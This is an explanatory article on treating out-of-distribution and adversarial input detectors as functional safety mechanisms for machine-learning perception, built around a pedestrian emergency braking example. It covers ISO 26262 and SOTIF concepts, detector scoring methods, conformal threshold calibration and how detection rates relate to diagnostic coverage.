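# Detectors of adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs as functional safety mechanisms

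## What a safety mechanism is and where an input detector fits

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with harm caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Every part eventually fails, so safety engineers estimate how often each one will, work out which failures could hurt somebody, and add safety mechanisms. A safety mechanism is a technical means of detecting or controlling a failure so that the system reaches or keeps a safe state. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), the vocabulary volume of the car industry's main functional safety standard, ISO 26262, gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors measuring the same thing. If the readings differ by 5 °C or more, the system treats the difference as a fault and switches to a safe state. But if something pushes both sensors off in the same direction, the difference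 stays small and the comparison misses the fault. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes two elements fail together.

Many cars, aircraft and robots now perceive their surroundings through machine learning models, whose behaviour comes from training examples instead of hand-written rules. Such a model can go wrong even when every part is working, because an input is unlike its training data or because someone has tampered with the scene. One way to address this is to add a detector, a component that scores a sensor input, or the model's processing of it, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A detector looks much like the temperature comparison on a block diagram, but that resemblance is not enough to treat them as the same kind of mechanism.

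### A car that brakes for pedestrians

A car with automatic emergency braking is travelling at 50 km/h. Its forward-facing camera delivers 30 images a second. A model searches each image for pedestrians, and the system brakes if one is in the car's path. A detector scores the same images and raises an alarm when one looks abnormal. The car covers 13.9 metres a second, or just under half a metre between images.

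A close published counterpart is SMIRK, an open-source demonstrator of pedestrian emergency braking. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK's machine learning component, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the component is acceptably safe. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its makers stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. It processes 10 images a second at speeds up to 70 km/h, so the simulated car can travel almost two metres between images. SMIRK is designed only for easy conditions, namely clear daylight, a single-lane country road, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The conditions a system is designed for are called its operational design domain (ODD).

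A hazard is a potential source of harm, and Borg and colleagues identified two. The system might miss a pedestrian and fail to brake, or it might brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. They rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, but judged that the driver has a good chance of controlling the situation by braking. They rated ghost braking as somewhat less severe but much harder to control, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. Braking whenever in doubt is therefore not a safe default, and any detector that can trigger or block the brakes can contribute to either hazard.

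### Faults, errors, failures and integrity levels

Safety engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses more or less interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) arranges the three in a causal chain. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant for years, and many errors never affect anything outside the system.

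In the example, a cracked solder joint in the camera would be a fault. It corrupts a block of pixels, and the corrupted image is an error. If the car then fails to brake for a child, that is a failure of the braking function. But missing a pedestrian in one image need not cause that failure, because another image arrives 33 milliseconds later. The SMIRK requirements allow for this by tolerating isolated misses but limiting repeated ones. Within 50 metres, the pedestrian recognition component may miss up to 7% of pedestrians. Separately, in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image. The number of wrong images is therefore not the number of dangerous failures, and the difference matters greatly when measuring how much a detector catches.

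How much protection a function needs depends on its integrity level. The general industrial standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. ISO 26262 adapts that standard to road vehicles and uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most stringent. Engineers assign an ASIL by rating how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the people involved could control it. Aviation software has design assurance levels from A, where failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where failure has no effect on safety. The scales do not convert neatly into one another, but on all of them a higher level brings stricter demands on the development process and on the evidence. In the car standard, it also brings stricter demands on the share of hardware faults that safety mechanisms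 must cover.

*Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip maker Microchip, defines a safe state as an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk. For a driver assistance function, reaching one is often easy because the system can switch the function off and tell the driver, who continues driving an ordinary car. A driverless vehicle can't do this because it has no driver to take over.

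### Three causes of harm

Nobody can predict when a memory cell will flip or a connector will corrode, but across a large fleet these random hardware failures occur at a fairly steady rate, which engineers express in failures per billion hours of operation. Functional safety and ISO 26262 are best suited to failures of this kind. The standard also covers systematic faults such as software bugs, which have no natural failure rate and which engineers address mainly through a disciplined development process.

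The second cause is a functional insufficiency, a limit of specification or performance that can cause harm although nothing has broken. The pedestrian model may run exactly as its developers built it and still miss a man carrying a mattress. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers deviations from it. Functional insufficiencies are covered by ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, whose introduction names machine learning as an area where they arise. ISO acknowledges there that they could be considered systematic faults, but it prescribes separate measures for them. Engineers look for triggering conditions, the features of a scene that expose a weakness, and test until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A rate per hour is hard to establish because it depends on where and when people drive.

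The third cause is deliberate attack, which security engineers handle. The overview of causes in ISO 21448 assigns attacks on vehicle vulnerabilities to a different standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Security work starts from a threat model, which states what an attacker knows, can change and wants. Attacks do not occur at a constant rate, and an attacker will try the weakest spot first. The two disciplines are separate enough that Borg and colleagues left security out of their safety case, on the ground that SOTIF excludes it.

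An input detector may raise the same alarm for a hardware fault, a functional insufficiency or an attack. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024), a survey, lists threats that such a component may have to handle during operation, including defective pixels, snow and fog, objects outside the model's known classes, and malicious changes to the scene. To judge how far the alarm can be trusted, an engineer therefore needs three kinds of evidence: failure rates for the hardware, scenario tests for the functional insufficiencies, and an argument about what a capable attacker could do.

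### From the sensor to the brakes

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, describes an autonomous system as a chain of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. The camera does the sensing, the pedestrian model is part of the understanding step, the decision logic determines whether a collision is near, and the brakes act. Older safety monitors sit towards the end of the chain, where they check decisions against simple rules, and they tend to rely on the perception output being correct.

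In pedestrian braking, that trust is the weak point, and simpler sensors do not remove it. Ferreira and colleagues illustrate this with emergency braking. A laser can measure the distance to an obstacle but cannot tell a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it should slow down a little. A car that stopped for every object the laser detected would be hard to use. Only a learned model can extract the distinction from raw camera pixels, so the model itself needs monitoring.

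A detector has no effect without logic that turns its alarms into a decision. The two together form a runtime monitor, and the details of the logic determine which hazard the monitor can reduce. In SMIRK, for example, the radar first detects an object and the software calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, the pedestrian model examines the latest camera image. If the model detects a pedestrian, and only then, the image goes on to the anomaly detector, which checks whether it resembles the training data. A rule engine then applies common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly, and the car brakes if enough confidence remains.

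In this arrangement the detector can prevent ghost braking, but it can't catch a missed pedestrian, because it never runs when the model finds nobody. Worse, a false alarm from the detector may suppress braking for a real pedestrian. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier description of the same project, instead has the system stop relying on the model's output and ask the driver to take over when an image appears highly anomalous. In the 50 km/h example, the detector scores every image regardless of what the model finds, so it has a chance of catching a missed pedestrian.

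### Unusual inputs and manipulated inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data on which the developers trained the model. Hodge and colleagues draw a picture that helps explain how such inputs relate to the ODD. The largest region, W, is everything the system could meet in the world. W contains C, the ODD, where the manufacturer undertakes to provide safety. C contains M, the part that the model has learned. M has holes, labelled B, where the model has failed to learn something it should have.

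Their example is a traffic sign detector for European cars. A Chinese road sign lies outside C, because nobody claimed the car would handle it. A rare European sign, present in only a few training images, lies inside C but outside M. A type B hole appears when the developers choose the training settings with the best overall score and the resulting model happens not to have learned one particular sign. Hodge and colleagues count both the part of C outside M and the holes as OOD with respect to the model, though both are inside the ODD.

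If the emergency brake's ODD excludes heavy snow and the car drives into a blizzard, the safety claim no longer applies and the right response is to stop relying on the function. But the manufacturer has promised to handle pedestrians on clear days, so missing one in an unusual costume counts against the system. A detector's alarm in that case is useful only if the car can respond sensibly to it.

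Inputs can drift out of the learned region in several ways. The most common is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between input and correct answer, p(y|x), stays the same. The standard example is a model trained on daytime images and used at night, when brightness and contrast differ but the correct label for a pedestrian does not. A novelty is an object from a category the model does not have, such as a dog when the model has no dog category. Objects from familiar categories can also appear in unfamiliar forms. Ferreira and colleagues mention a pedestrian model trained in summer and then used on people in winter clothes.

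An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered, digitally or physically, to make the model err. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of black lines painted on a road so that a model takes them for a lane. By their definition, the attacker changes ordinary data so that the model fails with high confidence. An adversarial image may therefore look much less strange than a snowstorm, and they warn that such inputs are likely to fool general-purpose monitors. Both kinds of input can be called abnormal, but testing a detector on snowstorms doesn't show whether it can detect painted lines.

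### Four outcomes and a threshold

Each time the detector scores an image, one of four things happens.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Input that should raise an alarm** | True positive (TP): correct alarm | False negative (FN): missed input |
| **Acceptable input** | False positive (FP): false alarm | True negative (TN): correct silence |

The detection rate is the share of inputs that raise an alarm among those that should, TP/(TP + FN). The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable inputs that raise an alarm, FP/(FP + TN). The input detector's false negatives and false positives are easy to confuse with those of the pedestrian model, which are missed pedestrians and detections of pedestrians who aren't there.

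Designers choose the score at which the detector raises an alarm. If the score rises as images become stranger, a lower threshold catches more abnormal images but also rejects more good ones. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) measured this trade-off in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, then mixed in images from elsewhere. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the foreign images, one combination of network and detection method also rejected about 10% of the ordinary images when the foreign ones were photographs of house numbers. It rejected about 56% when they were general photographs from a larger collection, which resemble the training data more closely. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false alarm rate and the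 kind of abnormal input used to measure it.

The unit of a false alarm rate also matters. At 30 frames a second, a rate of 1% per frame means an average of 18 false alarms a minute.

A more awkward difficulty, in the first row of the table, is deciding which inputs should raise an alarm. Henriksson and colleagues count outliers, meaning images from outside the training distribution, and most research on these detectors has a similar focus. Safety engineers, however, care about dangerous failures. Ferreira and colleagues point out that many OOD inputs are harmless and some in-distribution inputs are unsafe, and they argue for judging monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions. If the pedestrian model makes most of its dangerous mistakes on in-distribution images, a detector could flag nearly every OOD image and still catch few of those mistakes.

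Functional safety uses diagnostic coverage to credit a mechanism for the failures it catches. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, a glossary of the standard's terms, defines diagnostic coverage as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that the safety mechanisms detect or control. Two temperature sensors fit that definition easily. To credit the detector in the braking example the same way, an engineer would assign it a percentage and subtract that share of the missed pedestrians from the car's rate of dangerous failures. But in most of those cases no hardware has failed, and the alarm depends on how unusual an image looks. What would the engineer have to know to assign that percentage?

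## How detectors decide that an input is abnormal

To assign a percentage to a detector, an engineer has to know what its score measures. Every detector scores a stand-in for danger, such as the brightness of an image or the model's confidence in its answer. Its designers hope that the stand-in changes when the model is about to go wrong. If it stays the same, no useful threshold will produce an alarm.

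*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts detectors by whether they check the operating conditions, the input data or the model's processing of that data. In its example, a model has to find the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. Checks on the conditions and the image run before the model, so an alarm from them concerns the input alone. Checks on the model's internal values or outputs run afterwards, and an alarm from them can mean either that the input is abnormal or that the model has misread an ordinary one. The score does not distinguish between these two cases.

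### Checks on the raw input

The simplest detector compares measured conditions with the limits of the ODD. For the landing aircraft, Dario and colleagues use six numbers describing its position and attitude. For instance, the distance to the runway must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, and the roll angle must be within 10 degrees of level. Satellite positioning and motion sensors could supply these values in flight. The check takes almost no computation, and engineers can verify the rules because they are explicit. However, it cannot detect a violation in a condition that nobody measures. The ODD in this example also excludes fog and rain, but the dataset held no weather information, so the monitor could not check for either.

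A second option is to measure the image itself. Dario and colleagues compute the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges in every training image. They fit a statistical distribution to each property and mark off the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%. A new image raises an alarm if any of the four properties falls in its extreme range. This also takes little computation, but if each check rejects 1% of ordinary images, the four together can reject up to 4%. Such checks suit sensor defects, bad lighting and bad weather. Ferreira and colleagues point out that the checks miss new kinds of object and familiar objects in unfamiliar forms. For example, a pedestrian in an unusual costume on a sunny day barely changes the brightness of the picture.

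An autoencoder can pick up more of the content. This is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. Having learned only from training images, it tends to rebuild similar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly. With d pixel values xᵢ and rebuilt values x̂ᵢ, a common form of the reconstruction error is

R(x) = (1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

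and the alarm sounds when R(x) exceeds a fixed threshold. The cost is a second neural network running on every image. Ferreira and colleagues also warn that two networks trained on the same data need not learn the same features. The autoencoder may rebuild a scene perfectly that the pedestrian model cannot interpret, or stumble over one that the pedestrian model handles well.

Some detectors monitor inputs other than images. In *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) monitor a small network that estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages. Because the network has so few input values, a detector can model their distribution directly. They compared two detectors based on distances with two based on estimated densities. The density-based detectors needed considerably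 more computing and memory, especially during training. None of the four caught every kind of disturbance, and the best choice depended on the disturbance, such as a constant offset in the signal or a shift in time.

### Distances and patterns inside the model

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output. Images that the model treats alike tend to produce similar activations in the later layers. A detector can therefore store these activations for the training images and raise an alarm when a new image's activations are far from all of them.

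The question is how to measure "far". Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the average activations μₖ of each category k, and one covariance matrix S that describes how activations spread around those averages. For a new image with activations f(x), the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category is

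D(x) = minₖ (f(x) − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μₖ)

The matrix S⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images hardly vary. Suppose two activations vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 4. A deviation of 2 adds 16 to the score in the first but only 0.25 in the second. Lee and colleagues also calculate the distance at several layers and combine the results, because early layers hold detail that later ones lose.

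This method assumes that the activations of each category form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption statistically and rejected it. Their alternative assumes no particular shape. It stores the activations of the training images, scales every vector to length one, and scores a new image by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. They used k = 50 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The scaling proved essential because ordinary images tend to have long activation vectors, so without scaling, two of them can be far apart.

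Sun and colleagues also timed the methods on ImageNet. Classifying and scoring an image took about 7 milliseconds when the score came from the output, 10 with nearest neighbours and 36 with the Mahalanobis distance. Keeping only a random 1% of the training images cut the nearest-neighbour time to 7 milliseconds with similar detection. The Mahalanobis time exceeds the emergency brake's 33 milliseconds per image, but it would probably be shorter for a pedestrian model, which would have far fewer categories to compare than ImageNet's 1,000.

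A pedestrian may fill only a small corner of the picture, so a single distance for the whole image can easily fail to reflect it. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) therefore applies the nearest-neighbour idea region by region. It works with models that assign a category to every pixel, and it produces a map of scores instead of a single number. This requires a separate search for each region.

A simpler option is to compare activations with recorded patterns. In the runway example, Dario and colleagues collect the activations behind every correct detection in the training images, group them, and enclose each group in a box of permitted values. At runtime, the monitor rejects a detection whose activations fall outside all the boxes. Other monitors store only which neurons were active and count how many differ in a new pattern. Both comparisons are fast. But the runway monitor takes its activations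 from detected objects, so it has nothing to check when the model finds no objects. In a car, the same design could flag a doubtful detection of a pedestrian but not a pedestrian the model missed.

Monitors that use activations from the whole image avoid that gap, but they still depend on the information the model retains. If the model encodes a man carrying a mattress in the same way as roadside clutter, the resulting activations are close to ordinary ones by every distance measure.

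Some detectors use a second network trained on the model's known failures. The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes several, including one that searches a traffic sign detector's features for signs the detector has missed. This approach comes closest to what a safety engineer wants, because the score tracks the model's errors rather than how unusual the input is. However, it needs many examples of past failures and gives little assurance about new kinds of failure.

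### Scores from the output

A classifier ends with one number per category, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

pₖ(x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The oldest and simplest detector takes the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability, and raises an alarm when it is low. This costs practically nothing beyond running the model. Unfortunately, networks can be extremely confident about inputs far from anything in their training data. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, propose a different summary of the same logits, the energy score:

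E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

(The general version also has a temperature parameter, set to 1 here.) Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, so high energy is a sign of an abnormal input. The two scores can disagree, as an invented example with three categories shows.

| | Pedestrian logit | Cyclist logit | Vehicle logit | Maximum softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image A** | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.73 | −10.3 |
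| **Image B** | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | −5.0 |

A is the more suspicious image by softmax, because the model splits most of the probability between pedestrian and cyclist, but B is more suspicious by energy, because none of its logits is high. A might be a person wheeling a bicycle and B a plastic sheet blowing across the road. The two scores disagree because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all three would leave it unchanged. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. For A that is −10.3 + 10 = −0.3, the logarithm of 0.73. Familiar inputs tend to have a high largest logit and low energy, so adding the two cancels some of the information that a detector needs.

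In the example, the softmax score detects a possible confusion between two known categories that the energy score misses, and this confusion may matter more for braking than a sheet of plastic. Neither score helps when an unfamiliar object produces one very high logit. Most output scores come from work on image classification, where every image gets exactly one label. A pedestrian detector outputs a variable number of boxes, or none, and Dario and colleagues note that few methods handle that case.

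A detector can also run several models and measure how much they disagree, but this takes more computation. An ensemble consists of separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from a single network by randomly switching off some of its neurons and repeating the calculation. The score can be as simple as the variance of the predictions, and a high value triggers the alarm. Ten runs take about ten times as long as one, unless the hardware can do them in parallel. Ferreira and colleagues judge that these methods either still need too much computation for real-time use or are not reliable enough for safety-critical systems, though they say this could change quickly. Both methods can fail when the predictions agree on a wrong answer. For example, networks trained on similar data may all miss the man with the mattress, which keeps the variance low.

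### Consistency over time and between sensors

Some errors can be found only by comparing images or sensors. Pedestrians don't vanish from one image to the next, and a solid object in front of the car should show up in both the camera and the LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. One method in the survey by Rahman and colleagues maps each object from one camera's view to that of a second camera beside it, and also tracks objects over time. A gap in either comparison suggests that the object detector has missed something. Such checks don't require a model of what a normal image looks like, but they can reveal a missed pedestrian only if the person was detected in another image or by another sensor.

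A failed comparison does not show which side is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) addresses this with diagnostic graphs. Engineers first list the ways each module and output can fail. They then define tests whose results each depend on a small subset of those failures, and connect each test to the failures it covers. An algorithm searches for the failures that best explain all the test results together.

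The simplest example has a LiDAR obstacle detector, a camera obstacle detector and a fusion module that merges their two lists. One test compares the LiDAR list with the camera list, and another compares the camera list with the merged one. If both tests fail, either the camera list is faulty or both of the other lists are. The deterministic version of the method picks the explanation with the fewest faults, which here is the camera list. Other versions calculate probabilities or use a trained network, and an extension links the graphs of successive moments so that tests can span time. The calculation typically takes under 5 milliseconds, excluding the perception modules. An out-of-distribution detector can be added to the graph as another test, so the method is a natural way to combine several kinds of detector.

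This test has the same weakness as the two temperature sensors. If camera and LiDAR both miss the same obstacle, their lists agree and the test may pass. Antonante and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their deterministic test models explicitly allows for it. Their main probabilistic model, Noisy-OR, doesn't, because it multiplies a separate factor for each failure. Suppose a test has a 90% probability of detecting either failure and a 2% probability of a false alarm for each. If only the camera fails, the test fails with a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.98, or about 90%. If both sensors fail, the formula gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%, but if they miss the same obstacle, the true probability could be close to zero. An engineer worried about common-cause failures would need a different probability model, which Antonante and colleagues allow.

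### Detectors built for manipulated inputs

Some of the methods above also detect adversarial inputs, and Lee and colleagues designed theirs for both purposes. They combine the distances from different layers using a small classifier trained on examples, and found that training it on one simple attack was enough to detect three more complicated ones. Earlier detectors used other statistics of the activations, such as the density of training images around the input. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) lists several of these detectors and cites a report that attackers can evade them relatively easily.

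Feature squeezing uses a different property of many attacks, namely that they depend on fine detail. The detector makes a simplified copy g(x) of the image, for example by reducing the number of colours or smoothing out small variations, and runs the model on both versions. The score is the total difference between the two sets of probabilities:

A(x) = Σₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(g(x))|

Suppose the model gives "pedestrian" 5% and "empty road" 95% for the original, but 80% and 20% for the simplified copy. Each probability changes by 0.75, so the score is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, out of a maximum of 2. For an ordinary image, the model should give nearly the same answer for both versions. Each simplified copy requires another run of the model. The method can miss an attack, because a large printed pattern may survive the smoothing, and it can also raise a false alarm when smoothing removes a real but distant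 pedestrian, who may consist of little more than fine detail.

### Large pretrained models as monitors

Recent work uses foundation models, large networks trained on very broad data, to monitor smaller or more specialised ones. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, may recognise objects that never appeared in a pedestrian detector's training data. It can also supply activations for other detectors. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small scoring function on its internal representations to assess whether a driving trajectory is safe. In simulated scenarios new to the monitor, it kept the label "unsafe" for 89.6% of unsafe cases with one model and 88.4% with another, compared with about 5% and 39% for the vision-language models on their own.

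The drawback is the computing needed to run a second, very large model. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tries to do without one. Its robot runs on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements, and simple probes read that model's activations to tell whether the task has gone wrong. The probes matched or beat external vision-language monitors at detecting failed tasks, in simulation and on real robots. However, they are less independent than an external monitor, because a scene that distorts the model's activations also distorts the probes' input.

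### Setting the threshold

All of these scores need a threshold, which is usually set by scoring acceptable inputs held out of training. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sorts these scores and sets the threshold so that a chosen share lies above it. With 1,000 held-out images and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 950th score in ascending order. Sun and colleagues likewise accept 95% of normal data and need no abnormal examples. Rejecting 5% of normal images would cause frequent false alarms at a camera's frame rate, so a braking system would need a much lower rejection rate or some logic that combines several images.

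Researchers in this field often call normal inputs "positive", so their "false positive rate at 95%" is the share of abnormal inputs that pass as normal. This is a miss rate, not a false alarm rate.

The held-out data has to be properly separate. Dario and colleagues split their images by runway, because pictures of the same runway are so similar that a random split would have put near-copies on both sides. The designers' assumptions about future problems also matter. Scholz and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each kind of disturbance, which is reasonable for comparing methods, but in operation nobody knows in advance which disturbance will occur.

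Conformal calibration turns the same ranking idea into a guarantee. Take n acceptable calibration inputs and a new input x with score s(x), where higher means stranger. The conformal p-value is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s(x)) / (n + 1)

and the detector raises an alarm when p(x) is no greater than a chosen level α. With 999 calibration images and α = 1%, that happens when at most nine of them score as high as the new one. If the new image is acceptable and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and the chance that it lands in the top ten is 1%. The argument works for any score, good or bad, and the number of calibration images need not be large.

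The calibration set must be large if the target false alarm rate is very low. With n calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so if n is too small, the p-value can never reach the alarm threshold α. At 30 images a second, guaranteeing a rate of at most one false alarm an hour requires α = 1/108,000, and therefore at least 107,999 calibration images.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the random choice of both calibration data and new input, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains. A fleet with an unlucky calibration set could have a false alarm rate above the guaranteed one for as long as it uses that set. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a score made of random numbers would satisfy it without distinguishing abnormal inputs from normal ones. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) adds that strict control of false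 alarms often reduces detection power.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that swapping the new acceptable input with any calibration input would not change their joint distribution. Driving conditions routinely violate this assumption. For example, if a detector is calibrated in June, low sun and wet roads in November can move its false alarm rate well away from α, even if those conditions are still inside the ODD. Successive video images are also a problem, because 100,000 images from a few drives contain much less information than 100,000 images of separate scenes.

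Several methods try to relax the assumption. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) gives the calibration scores different weights when it computes the threshold, aiming to keep the alarm rate meaningful as a signal changes. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites a proof that ordinary conformal calibration remains valid for many kinds of dependent data, but with a weaker guarantee. These approaches help when change is gradual or measurable, but they help much less with changes such as the first snowfall in a region where nobody has collected snow data.

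Calibration can also control misses instead of false alarms. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) does this for a camera-based fire alarm, and the driving monitor built on vision-language models calibrates its "safe" and "unsafe" labels separately. The "coverage" reported for the monitor's unsafe cases is the conformal term for how often the correct label is included, not diagnostic coverage. A controlled miss rate is still much closer to what functional safety requires, but it depends on a calibration set of dangerous inputs that resemble those the system will meet in service. People can collect such examples for fires, but the driving monitor's had to come from a simulator. They were correlated frames from whole trajectories, which breaks exchangeability, a problem acknowledged in the paper's limitations section.

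## From detection rate to diagnostic coverage

In a glossary that follows IEC 61508, the equipment maker Schneider Electric gives the formula for diagnostic coverage. The rate of dangerous failures, λD, consists of a part that diagnostics detect, λDD, and a part that they miss, λDU:

DC = λDD / λD

λDU = (1 − DC) × λD

A detector with a 95% detection rate could have almost any diagnostic coverage, because the detection rate describes inputs in a test set, while diagnostic coverage describes failures in service and gives more weight to the frequent ones.

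### What each level of coverage leaves

IEC 61508 and Part 5 of ISO 26262, the part on hardware, both rate diagnostic techniques as low, medium or high, which stand for coverage of 60%, 90% and 99%. Suppose that the pedestrian model in the 50 km/h car makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours of driving, or 0.001 times an hour. (The figure is invented.)

| Coverage | Undetected dangerous errors per hour | Average time between them |
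|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.001 | 1,000 hours |
| **60% (low)** | 0.0004 | 2,500 hours |
| **90% (medium)** | 0.0001 | 10,000 hours |
| **99% (high)** | 0.00001 | 100,000 hours |

Raising coverage from 90% to 99% cuts the remaining rate to a tenth. Even the rate in the last row is a thousand times the ISO 26262 target for random hardware failures that violate an ASIL D safety goal, which is less than 10⁻⁸ per hour. That target doesn't apply to model errors, but a detector would need 99.999% coverage to reach it from 0.001 per hour.

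In the car standard, coverage feeds into the single-point fault metric. A single-point fault is one that leads directly to the violation of a safety goal in a part without any safety mechanism. If the part does have a mechanism, the faults that get past it are residual faults. The metric is the share of the safety-related hardware's total failure rate that belongs to neither group:

SPFM = 1 − Σ(λSPF + λRF) / Σλ

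For example, suppose an image sensor fails 100 times per billion hours and a memory fails 300 times, and any of these failures could stop the car from braking. If safety mechanisms cover 90% of the sensor's failures and 99% of the memory's, 10 + 3 = 13 failures out of 400 remain, and the metric is 96.75%. ISO 26262 sets targets of 90% for ASIL B, 97% for ASIL C and 99% for ASIL D, so this hardware would meet the target for B and narrowly miss the one for C. Part 5 of the 2011 edition puts the metrics in a normative annex and the evaluation of coverage in an informative one (ISO, 2011). Its typical coverage percentages are therefore guidance, and an engineer still has to justify the figure for a particular design.

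IEC 61508 links the same percentages to integrity levels through the safe failure fraction, which also counts failures that do no harm. A complex component with no backup can support SIL 1 with a fraction of at least 60%, SIL 2 with at least 90% and SIL 3 with at least 99%. A claim of 99% coverage can therefore determine whether a design needs a redundant channel.

### Why the measure works for hardware

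Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, describe how engineers define a safety mechanism: they list the types of fault that could cause a given failure, then design a way to detect each type and a reaction to each detection. For hardware, the list is manageable. A memory cell can stick at 0 or 1, a wire can break, and a clock can run too fast or too slow.

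The conference presentation *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms* describes how engineers then analyse a chip. They divide it into parts and subparts, start with a conservative estimate of coverage for each, refine the estimates where necessary, and combine them into metrics for the whole chip. According to *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro*, the underlying estimates may come from failure rates in recognised industry sources, from field returns or tests, or from expert judgement.

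Engineers test the estimates by fault injection. They simulate the chip, force one signal to a wrong value and check whether the safety mechanism reacts, then repeat this at many other points in the circuit. They know where to inject faults because the design files list every signal. Another presentation, *Functional Safety Verification for ISO 26262*, notes that the standard recommends such tests at ASIL A and B and highly recommends them at C and D.

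The method has limits even for hardware. *Active Learning For Repairable Hardware Systems With Partial Coverage* (2025) replaces the constant failure rates in the traditional formula with rates that change over time. If the poorly covered parts of a machine wear out faster than the rest, its coverage falls as it ages, even though the diagnostics have not changed.

A safety mechanism can also cause harm. The presentation on fault analysis distinguishes the active part of a mechanism, where a fault may violate a safety goal on its own, from the passive part, where a fault can do so only in combination with another fault. The anomaly detector in SMIRK would be in the active part because it can block braking for a real pedestrian.

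### What belongs in the denominator

Diagnostic coverage has to be calculated from the model's errors, and OOD inputs are a poor substitute for them. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps. At a brightness factor of two, the classifier's accuracy fell from about 94% to 80%, so it still labelled four out of five images correctly, although it is debatable whether those images are OOD.

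They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every foreign image and accepts every familiar one, in 54 combinations of dataset and network. When the foreign images came from new categories, this detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It did worse with altered images, such as blurred or adversarial ones. The missed share would probably be larger on an ordinary drive, where foreign images are rarer than in these tests.

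The choice of denominator can change which detector ranks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, and the one that encloses the training activations in boxes caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of OOD images.

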